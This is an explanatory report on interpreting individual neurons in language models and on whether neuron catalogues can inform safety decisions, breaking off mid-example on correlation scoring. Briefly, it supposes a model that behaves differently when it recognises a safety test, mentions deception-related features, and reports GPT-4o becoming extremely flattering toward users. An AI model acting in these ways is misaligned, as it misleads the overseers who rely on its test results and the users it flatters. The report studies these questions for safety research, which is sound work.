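# Interpreting the neurons of AI models: safety insight or uninterpreted data

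## What a neuron is, and what would count as insight

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. A large language model uses billions of numbers to turn text into more text. A training process, not a person, set these numbers by adjusting them little by little until the output was good. Engineers can print out any of them. People who have to judge whether a model is safe would like to know why it gave a particular answer and how it will act in a situation its developers never tried, but they cannot learn either from a list of the numbers.

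One approach is to find out what each of the network's neurons does, since these are its small working units. Researchers used to do this by hand, one neuron at a time. Since 2023, language models have done much of this work on other language models. Software gathers the passages that a neuron responds to most strongly, and a second model writes a short description of what they have in common. For the largest models, a complete catalogue of these descriptions would have millions of entries, one for each neuron. Researchers disagree over whether such a catalogue would help anyone judge a model's safety. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing what a neuron computes, which is simple enough to work out on paper.

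### What one neuron computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The model's layers run in order, and each one reads this state and adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a prediction of the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each token separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP part.

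In most current models a neuron has three lists of numbers of its own, all as long as the residual stream: a gate vector, an up vector and an output vector. They stay fixed once training ends. The usual name for this design is SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the model families that use it. With $x$ for the residual stream at the current token, the neuron's formula, as given by Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, comes to this:

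$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x \qquad a = \text{Swish}(g) \times u$$

$$\text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which measures how well the state matches the vector. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. The product $a$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds $a \times w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Only $a$ varies from token to token, and it sets how much of the fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ is added to the state and with which sign. A neuron "fires" when $a$ is far from zero.

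In a toy model whose residual stream has three entries, suppose a neuron has the gate vector (1, 0.5, 0), the up vector (0.5, 1, −0.5) and the output vector (0, 0.1, −0.2). This example omits a rescaling step that real models apply first. If the state at some token is (1, 2, −1), the gate match is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. The up match is 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3. The activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.28, so the neuron adds (0, 0.53, −1.06) to the state, which becomes (1, 2.53, −2.06).

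On another token the state might be (4, −4, 2). The gate match is 2 again, but the up match is now −3, so the activation is −5.28 and the neuron pushes the state in the opposite direction, by (0, −0.53, 1.06). If the gate match were −4 and the up match 3, the activation would be about −0.22, and the neuron would barely change the state.

A neuron of this kind therefore has two directions of firing, its positive and negative poles, and they can have different meanings. In most neurons a negative gate match is uncommon, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), so the sign of the up match usually decides which pole fires. But two negative matches also multiply to a positive activation, and this matters a good deal for a neuron that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. Its output vector points towards the word "again". From its weights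 they expected mostly positive activations, but when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate match and a negative up match, so they were negative. On those tokens the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". The strongest cases had an obvious connection with "again" only where both matches were negative, about 17% of the time, for example on the word "once". A tool that collected just the largest positive and negative activations would have missed these cases.

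Neurons in older models are simpler. Each GPT-2 neuron has one input vector, and its activation function flattens negative values almost to zero, so the neuron in effect has a single pole.

### Neurons, features and the tools for studying them

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an architectural reason to study neurons rather than some other set of numbers. One could apply any invertible transformation to the residual stream, undo it in the weights that read from the stream, and have exactly the same model with completely different entries in the stream, so no single entry is special. The hidden units of an MLP are different because the nonlinear step acts on each of them separately, and rotating them would change what the model computes. This makes training more likely to line concepts up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

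Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. People often treat the two words as synonyms, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that polysemanticity is an observed behavior and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

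The account depends on the fact that a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for a number of almost perpendicular directions that grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more concepts than dimensions causes interference, because a concept that is present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. This does little harm when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much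 of this applies to real networks.

If superposition holds, the natural unit is a direction in the model's internal state, one that may run across many neurons. In this report a feature is such a direction when a trained tool has found it and it is meant to stand for one concept. (The word has looser uses; Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and commit themselves to none.) The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

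$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Here the $d$'s are the features, $b$ is a constant, and training pushes nearly all of the $f$'s to zero on any given token. The equation is approximate, and whatever the sum leaves out is part of the model but not of the dictionary. Neurons are already units of the model, but the set of features depends in part on how someone trained the SAE.

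Researchers also use ablation and steering on both neurons and features. Ablation means switching a neuron or feature off and watching what changes in the model's output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model and saw its prediction error rise by 2.9%. Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In May 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the public try a version of Claude with a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature added to its internal state at every word. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, reports that the chatbot brought up the bridge in every reply, whatever the user asked.

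A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the model's internal state. To build a probe for truth, for example, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand true and false statements, records the state for each, and fits a single direction that separates the two groups. A probe needs labelled examples and a question chosen in advance, but it doesn't need a description of any neuron, which gives it an advantage over methods that need one.

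### From single neurons to features and back

Interest in single neurons began with image models. Tigges and colleagues trace it to Le and colleagues (2012), Zeiler and Fergus (2014), and several later studies that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. The most ambitious statement of this interest was *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, which proposed understanding a network neuron by neuron, along with the connections between neurons. They had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google.

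They set a high standard of evidence, offering seven separate arguments that one family of neurons responds to curves at particular angles. They generated images that made the neurons fire and found curves in them. When they rotated pictures, one neuron stopped firing as the next started. They also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, and it largely reproduced the behaviour of the original. Few neurons have been studied as closely since.

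The same essay gave the field's standard example of a neuron that is hard to interpret this way. Neuron 4e:55 fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues denied that these had any subtle feature in common, though Cammarata now thinks the cats and cars share a V shape. They explained that such neurons were a serious obstacle because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can read them separately off a single weight. They called the presumed cause superposition.

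Language models then took over part of the work. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, 2026). Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and many researchers took this as a sign that neurons were the wrong unit.

That same year Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which replaced the neurons of a small one-layer model with SAE features, and in 2024 it extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some features there were associated with deception and with making bioweapons, and Lee saw them as the beginnings of tools to detect or even prevent misbehaviour. Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, was more guarded. In a July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, he wrote that a year earlier he would have named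 superposition as the most important open problem, but that there had been a lot of progress on it since. He would have ranked second the problem of getting from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model.

Confidence in SAEs weakened in 2025, when several studies found that they did not always beat simpler methods, and some researchers went back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues for the 2026 ICML conference, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which means roughly that accounting for a given behaviour takes no more neurons than features. Cammarata, who started the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an American interpretability company, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He argued that most neurons in modern language models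 are understandable after all. A technical companion by Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, followed on 10 November. Some people at OpenAI called the essay historic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

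### Four things that go by the name of understanding

Part of this quarrel is about evidence. Another part comes from the word "understand", which people in the debate use for at least four different achievements:

- Description: someone has a short text about what makes a neuron fire or what it does.
- Activity: given the description and a new passage, a person or a model can predict where the neuron will fire, and how strongly.
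- Behaviour: from what they know about the neurons, researchers can predict what the model will write or do in a case that nobody has tried.
- Decision: someone who has to release, restrict, retrain or monitor the model chooses better than they would have without this knowledge.

None of these guarantees the next. A description can read well but predict activity badly, as a description of the "again" neuron would if its author had seen only the largest activations. A description can also predict activity accurately without predicting the model's behaviour. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might prepare a capital letter for the next word or add one to a count of sentences. The description is correct in both cases, but the effects on the output are quite different. OpenAI also warned that its descriptions recorded correlations and might fail on unfamiliar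 kinds of text, which are the kinds a safety team worries about. Even an accurate prediction of behaviour may not inform a decision. Researchers could predict that Golden Gate Claude would bring up the bridge, but no safety decision depended on that prediction.

Better decisions are also possible without the earlier steps. For example, a probe that reliably flags dangerous requests is useful to a company even if the company has never described any neurons.

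Cammarata's claims are mostly about description. His central estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though he says the figure depends on what counts as "one thing". Tigges and colleagues focus on activity. They ask whether a description lets a judge model predict a neuron's firing, simulate it token by token, and write text that activates it. One of their tests goes a little further by measuring how much of the damage from ablating a neuron the simulation can repair. That still covers only one neuron's contribution on given text, which is some way short of predicting what the whole model will do.

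In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from many institutions, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set the standard for insight at behaviour or decision. They judge understanding by the ability to predict what a network does or to reach practical goals with it. They treat description as a middle step, after taking the network apart and before validating the result. Nanda's main worry also concerns behaviour or decision. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. He also objects to the descriptions themselves, because he finds Cammarata's notion of a single meaning too loose and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

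The public was excited about the decisions interpretability might inform. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, imagines that "solved" interpretability would let people switch off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, explain exactly why it did something strange, and watch its internals live while it works for users. It says the field is very far from this. In *I Can See Everything*, also from October 2026, the blogger thezvi thinks the new work is important and likely to help with some useful tasks, but finds no support in it for the belief that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) will soon be achieved.

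So a reader can accept every figure that Goodfire has published about descriptions and activity and still doubt that any of it will improve a safety decision. Much of the argument in October overlooked this. Even a much better score for descriptions wouldn't settle the matter unless someone also showed the remaining steps from a description to a better safety decision.

### A working definition of insight

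In this report, an insight is a true claim about a model that comes from examining its internals, could not have been learned more easily another way, and bears on a safety decision. Each condition excludes something that could easily be mistaken for insight.

Truth is the obvious condition, but it is harder to check than it sounds. A description of a neuron can be fluent whether or not it is correct, and a reader with a million descriptions cannot test each by hand. The claim has to come from the model's internals because developers already test models from the outside, by giving them tasks and reading the answers, and interpretability should not get credit for what those tests find. The condition about effort requires a baseline, which is the simplest competing method given the same task and resources. That could be a probe, a direct question to the model, or an afternoon spent reading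 its transcripts. A claim bears on a decision if it would give someone responsible for the model reason to act differently.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has passed its safety tests, and the catalogue contains a neuron with the description "text that reads like a test". By itself this description is an annotation. It misleads if the neuron really fires on exam questions of every sort. If the neuron does fire on the safety tests, but switching it off changes nothing in the model's answers, the developer has learned something true that has no bearing on the release. But if the model starts to fail tests it had passed when the neuron is switched off, and the failures don't simply come from general damage to the model, the developer has reason to distrust the earlier results and hold the model back. This finding counts as insight if the model had not already written in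 its visible reasoning that the situation looked like a test. If it had, anyone who read the reasoning could have raised the alarm for much less money.

The definition is narrow and leaves out a lot of good science. An account of how a model chooses rhymes may be true, surprising and worth having for its own sake without meeting it. The definition also makes a fault harder to rule out than to demonstrate. One well-understood neuron may be enough to show that a model has a particular fault, but ruling that fault out requires a catalogue that omits nothing that matters, including whatever neurons do only in combination.

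## Arguments over whether labelled parts add up to an understood whole

Long before anyone could catalogue all of a model's features, researchers hoped to use such a catalogue to rule out faults. In 2022, "Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, suggested listing every feature in a model and checking whether any was dangerous, a plan usually called enumerative safety. The plan is appealing because testing a model from the outside shows only how it behaved on the tests. A complete list of what the model represents would also cover situations nobody has tried, because the model would have to handle them using features on the list.

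Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Whatever a model does, it does by means of concepts that it represents internally.
2. Researchers can list all of these concepts and describe each one correctly.
3. Someone who reads the list can tell which entries are dangerous.
4. Therefore, a model whose list contains no dangerous entries is safe.

Elhage and colleagues had features in mind, but nobody knows how many features a model has, so it is hard to say when a list of them is complete. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, and the company's researchers thought the model might have many times more. A model's design does fix its number of neurons, and software can go through them one by one. If most neurons also turn out to have a meaning that people can understand, the plan looks more practical than it has for years, which helps explain the excitement of October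 2026.

### Cammarata's case for mapping the whole network

Cammarata recommends studying a network's own neurons and circuits, with software agents running many of the experiments, instead of first training an SAE or a similar tool to untangle them. His argument has four steps, here in paraphrase:

1. Networks learn by a single principle, or near enough everywhere that researchers can begin ordinary science on them now.
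2. With modern models and tools, this science goes much better than most people expect.
3. Understanding compounds, so the work gets easier as the map fills in.
4. Researchers may need little else, and interpretability may be far more tractable than they assumed, possibly in the near term.

He calls the last step highly speculative. He concludes from the other three only that a network's own mechanisms should be part of the toolkit.

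The single principle is generalisation, which groups similar things together. Superposition would be a second principle, because it puts unrelated things together. The difference should show in small networks. If Cammarata is right, a small image model has one neuron for cars of every kind, while a larger model has separate neurons for particular kinds. He reports this pattern in image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. He explains most of the remaining odd mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron, for example, began by detecting the letters "iy" and extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

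The claim that understanding compounds depends partly on whether a neuron's meanings grew out of one another, which would make each a clue to the others. If they were an arbitrary mixture, knowing one would reveal nothing about the rest.

A clever observer can find a common theme in almost anything. Some of the themes Cammarata found are hard to dispute. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both led back to "pr". But *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the invented example of a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Anyone who can spot that link could probably also find a theme in a random list, so a theme is worth little until it predicts which unseen passages will make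 the neuron fire.

Cammarata also allows for exceptions, estimating that he does not yet understand roughly 2–4% of the poles in one language model. Scientists can make good progress with that many open cases, but a safety guarantee would have to cover them too. In a model with a million neurons of two poles each, 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

To explain why understanding should compound, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved part constrains the parts around it. The comparison has some basis, because neurons in later layers take input from what earlier ones add to the residual stream, and researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly one neuron directly affects another. If a neuron for ships strongly drives a later neuron, a description of the later one that has nothing to do with ships is probably wrong or incomplete. Researchers who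 study neurons in isolation can't make this check. However, a solver who trusts a wrong crossword answer will make mistakes in the answers that cross it. The analogy doesn't show whether labelling errors shrink or spread as researchers describe more neurons, so that has to be tested.

Cammarata suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions, according to IBTimes UK.

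### What a list of concepts can leave out

Even if every neuron had a correct description, enumerative safety would still require someone to tell which neurons are dangerous, and for many neurons that question has no answer. A neuron that fires on text about nerve agents could help a model give instructions to a poisoner, but a model also has to recognise the subject to refuse such a request, or to answer a history student's question about the 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground. Whether the neuron contributes to harm depends on what the rest of the network does with its output, which the neuron's description does not include. Removing the neuron might make the model less safe if the model relied on it to refuse.

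Cammarata does not expect to find a single neuron for deception either. He considers "deception" a useful starting point, but thinks the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by looking. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that researchers could not find deception just by searching a list of labelled parts for bad entries. They would need a theory of how thousands of harmless-looking parts work together to produce a lie, and labelling more parts would not supply one.

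The premise that a model acts only through concepts it represents is also open to doubt. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may prefer one move to another because of the outcome of the whole search. It stores the result of the comparison, but it may not store the reason anywhere. A bacterium behaves in ways that serve its reproduction, although nothing inside it represents that goal. If a language model pursued an aim in this way, through many habits that each made sense separately, a complete list of its concepts could have no entry for the aim.

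Other parts of a computation may be impossible to understand in isolation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which tracks the repetitions but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a neuron in a model played a similar role, anyone who studied only the passages that made it fire would learn very little about it.

Another problem is how finely to divide concepts. Suppose a model handles coloured shapes using three concepts for colour and three for shape. Six entries are enough to describe it, but a tool with room for nine could instead store one for each combination, such as "red circle". Every entry would be accurate, yet the list would hide the most useful fact about the model, which is that it treats colour and shape separately. This problem mainly affects features, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. The number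 of neurons is fixed by the model, though whoever describes them still decides how fine the descriptions should be.

These objections are much stronger against guarantees about a model than against the search for faults, because a single labelled part can be enough to reveal a fault. The work can also be useful without a precise definition of "concept", just as biologists have learned a great deal about species while still disagreeing about what a species is.

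The objections are also weaker against a catalogue that records what neurons do. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as a car or a curve, and now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that decides which other parts run. He asks what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Such a catalogue could include a counter, but the counter's description could no longer be a few words about a set of passages. It would have to refer to other neurons, whose descriptions would refer to still others, so the reader would again need an account of the whole.

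### Known parts and an unknown machine

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a strange paradox that interpretability researchers know each individual part of a neural network but do not understand the system. Researchers can read every weight, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number at any point. They therefore know essentially everything about the matrix multiplications that a network performs, but have not learned from this what algorithm the multiplications carry out or why it suits the task.

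*The Beauty of Something Grown* presents perfect access as a big advantage over the natural sciences, where information is often hard to get. It is an advantage, but an experiment that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite suggests that access alone does not get researchers very far. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They had it run three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, which they treated as the chip's behaviours. For example, they disabled transistors one at a time and noted which games still started.

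Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they performed elementary functions that were not specific to any game. A neuroscientist might have been tempted to call them Donkey Kong transistors, which would have been misleading. The methods produced a lot of data with real structure in it, but they did not satisfactorily explain how the chip processes information, which engineers had understood for decades.

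Every transistor in the chip has one job, which is to act as a switch, so parts with clear jobs are not enough for an understanding of the whole. But the comparison is limited, because people can't tell what the chip is for from a transistor's job, whereas they can connect a neuron that fires on ships with the meaning of the text. A catalogue of neurons may be closer to a list of the named functions in a computer program, which is often a good place to start understanding the program.

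Engineers understand the 6502, so the chip is intelligible. The study therefore counts against particular methods, above all inferring what a part does from what stops working without it. Researchers who ablate neurons make the same kind of inference, so a "deception neuron" identified only by ablation could be no more specific to deception than the 6502's "Donkey Kong transistors" were to Donkey Kong.

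### Short explanations and rare exceptions

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a more general argument, which would apply to any catalogue, however well researchers made it:

1. An explanation helps people only if it is short enough for them to grasp and work with.
2. A frontier model's abilities depend on terabytes of weights, and no simple rules could replace them.
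3. So an explanation that people can grasp must leave out most of what the model does.
4. The rare cases that fit no simple rule are the ones that get lost.
5. Risks often arise in exactly those cases.
6. Therefore, such explanations are least reliable where safety most depends on them.

The essay supports the claim about terabytes by arguing that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, a far smaller program could probably replace the model. It also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

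Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding is closely related to compression, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. An equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. Similarly, a model that does well on unseen text must have picked up regularities in its training data, so its internals should have some structure that a good explanation can capture. Besides being short, the explanation has to help a person understand, because a zip file is shorter than the original and explains nothing.

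They admit that this rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises. If it is false, they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable. They also accept that models may memorise some answers and handle others with bundles of faulty rules of thumb. An explanation of what a model has generalised will not cover those cases, so the argument from exceptions remains strong there.

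The requirement that an explanation be short enough to grasp is easier to dispute. Doctors consult medical encyclopaedias without memorising them, and a person or software agent could likewise look up only the catalogue entries that bear on one question. "Does this model behave differently when it recognises a test?" may have a short, true answer even if "How does this model work?" has none. Length is also a smaller problem than the risk that a short description omits something important. At 20 words each, descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would total about 6 million words, which one person could read in roughly ten working weeks.

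Short descriptions of neurons often fail on weak and unusual activations, even in cases that look clean. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic. It also activates more weakly on sea voyages in general, and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated until he found that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before each word. None of this is worrying, and Cammarata takes it as evidence that apparent oddities usually have a sensible explanation. But the description "Titanic" would not have covered these weak and unusual activations, which are the ones the argument is about.

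The AI Frontiers essay gives two less reassuring examples. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a compelling pattern. When they used a different dataset, the pattern vanished and the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team reported that it had spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used a group of components to perform one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

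The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a quality such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. The essay points out that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed, which suggests that individual components reveal less than how they are organised. That may be so, but a single pattern for honesty leaves out far more detail than a million descriptions do, and it can also fail in rare cases. The argument from exceptions therefore doesn't favour higher-level summaries, though it is a good reason to test every summary on unusual inputs.

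### Harmless neurons in combination

Nanda's objection is different, because it would hold even if every description were complete. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

The formula for a neuron shows how something like this could happen. Suppose that a later neuron has a gate match of −6 on ordinary text, and that the pointed-object neuron and the sock neuron each raise it by 4 when they fire. If only one fires, the gate match is −2, which Swish turns into about −0.24, so the later neuron does very little. If both fire, the gate match is 2 and Swish gives about 1.76. The two neurons together switch on a later neuron that neither would switch on alone, and this effect isn't included in either neuron's description.

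The catalogue in this example could still reveal the danger, because it includes an entry for the later neuron. A reader who discovered that this neuron fires on pointed objects together with socks, and that it promotes plans for world domination, would have good reason to worry. The objection therefore needs a combination that no single neuron represents. This is also possible, since a hundred neurons could each push the model's output slightly towards a harmful answer without any other neuron detecting that they were all doing so. To rule this out, researchers would have to examine the combinations directly.

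The number of pairs among $n$ neurons is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which for GPT-2 XL gives 307,200 × 307,199 / 2, or about 47 billion. GPT-2's neurons have in effect only one pole each. A newer model of the same size, whose neurons have two, would have 614,400 poles. Each pair of neurons could then fire in four ways, depending on the two signs, which makes about 189 billion pairs of poles. Larger groups and larger models make the totals grow very quickly:

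| Units to combine | Number | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 47 billion | 4.8 quadrillion |
| Poles in a two-pole model of that size | 614,400 | 189 billion | 39 quadrillion |
| Neurons in an imaginary larger model | 10 million | 50 trillion | 170 quintillion |

A person who judged one pair of neurons every second, without sleep, would need about 1,500 years to get through all the pairs in GPT-2 XL. A software agent that charged a hundredth of a US cent per judgement could do the job for about $4.7 million, which a large AI company could afford. At the same price, judging every group of three would cost around $480 billion, and a harmful combination could involve more than three neurons. The number of possible groups of any size in GPT-2 XL has more than 92,000 digits, so nobody will ever judge them all, even with better descriptions.

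Harmful combinations may still be possible to find. Most pairs may never interact in a way that matters, because the two neurons seldom fire on the same text or barely influence the same parts of the network. Software can calculate the direct connection between every pair of neurons from the weights, without reading any descriptions, and a modern chip can do this quickly for GPT-2 XL. Agents could then focus on the strong connections.

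Researchers could narrow the search further by considering only the most active neurons. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested predicted almost as well with only the strongest 7.8% of its neuron activations. If the same share were sufficient in a model the size of GPT-2 XL, the model would need about 24,000 neurons for a typical token. Those neurons form about 287 million pairs, or 0.6% of all pairs in the model. Researchers could also start with one suspicious answer and trace which neurons contributed to it.

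A search like this can find only what is reachable from its starting point. Researchers can start from a suspicious answer only if they have already seen one, and a search that starts from ordinary text will miss a combination that occurs only after some rare trigger. Nanda worries that researchers can't guarantee a complete picture, and the arithmetic supports him on that point.

But the same arithmetic applies to testing from the outside. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion three-token prompts. Developers still test models by choosing prompts that seem likely to reveal faults, and researchers can choose which combinations of neurons to study in the same way. The practical question is which kind of search finds more faults for the same effort.

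### A defender's replies to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), who works on interpretability at Stanford University, disputes the view that complex systems cannot have usable explanations. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to explain. He doesn't claim that current methods will succeed. The 6502 experiment is a reason for caution, because the chip is also closed, deterministic and man-made, yet the methods Jonas and Kording tried on it failed.

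Potts has firmer evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to improvements. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image classifiers to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for another family of language models. Study of how models keep track of word order helped make very long inputs possible. None of these results required a complete catalogue of a model's parts. They improved what models can do, but most do not bear on whether a model is safe.

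On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. He wrote in August 2025 that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that the gains so far seemed to come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one traced it to a circuit or particular activations. Potts would have been convinced that interpretability could work for safety if it had played a meaningful part.

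Potts also says that if his livelihood and reputation depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would put a massive effort into adversarial testing, with large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose weaknesses. He would rely on those teams for his main assessments in the near term. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, partly to strengthen the tests by analysing activations and partly because he expects the tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Neither use would require anyone to read every neuron or every combination of neurons, but both would require interpretability to find something the testers had missed.

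## Scoring a neuron's description against its activity

Readers of a catalogue of neurons need to know which descriptions to trust before they can use it to find something that testers missed. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had 307,200 descriptions to check, so they needed an automated test. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published that May, treats each description as a prediction. If "names of planets" is a good description of a neuron, someone who has read only that description should be able to mark where the neuron fires in a new passage.

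### From excerpts to a score

GPT-4 did two jobs. As the explainer it wrote descriptions, and as the simulator it turned them back into predicted activations. For each neuron of GPT-2 XL the procedure ran as follows:

1. Software ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of excerpts and recorded the neuron's activation at every token.
2. The explainer received a few of the excerpts with the strongest activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the number as five, each 64 tokens long. Beside every token stood its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The explainer wrote a short description of what made the neuron fire.
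3. The simulator received the description and a set of excerpts without the activations. It predicted a value between 0 and 10 for each token.
4. Software compared the predictions with the real activations.

The comparison uses the ordinary correlation coefficient. With $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

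The sums run over the tokens of all the excerpts together. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

The choice of excerpts for step 3 matters because neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain almost nothing to predict, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI's main figures therefore come from a "top-and-random" set of five excerpts with very strong activations and five chosen at random. The random excerpts are meant to lower the score of a description that is too broad.

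Correlation was partly a way to save money. Atkinson and Feucht also describe a more direct measure, which puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and records how far its predictions of the next token move. Call this distance $D_{\text{sim}}$, and let $D_{\text{mean}}$ be the distance when the neuron is stuck at its average value instead. The score is then

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

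so a simulation that does a quarter of the damage of a stuck neuron gets 0.75. This was too expensive to run on every neuron, and the team found correlation a reasonable substitute.

### How a description can miss a meaning and still score 0.97

Suppose a neuron fires strongly on the names of planets and weakly on the word "invoice", and the explainer has noticed only the planets. Over five tokens the real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both sets have an average of 2, so the correlation is

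$$r = \frac{(-2)(-2) + (-2)(-2) + (6)(8) + (-2)(-2) + (0)(-2)}{\sqrt{48}\ \sqrt{80}} = \frac{60}{61.97} \approx 0.97$$

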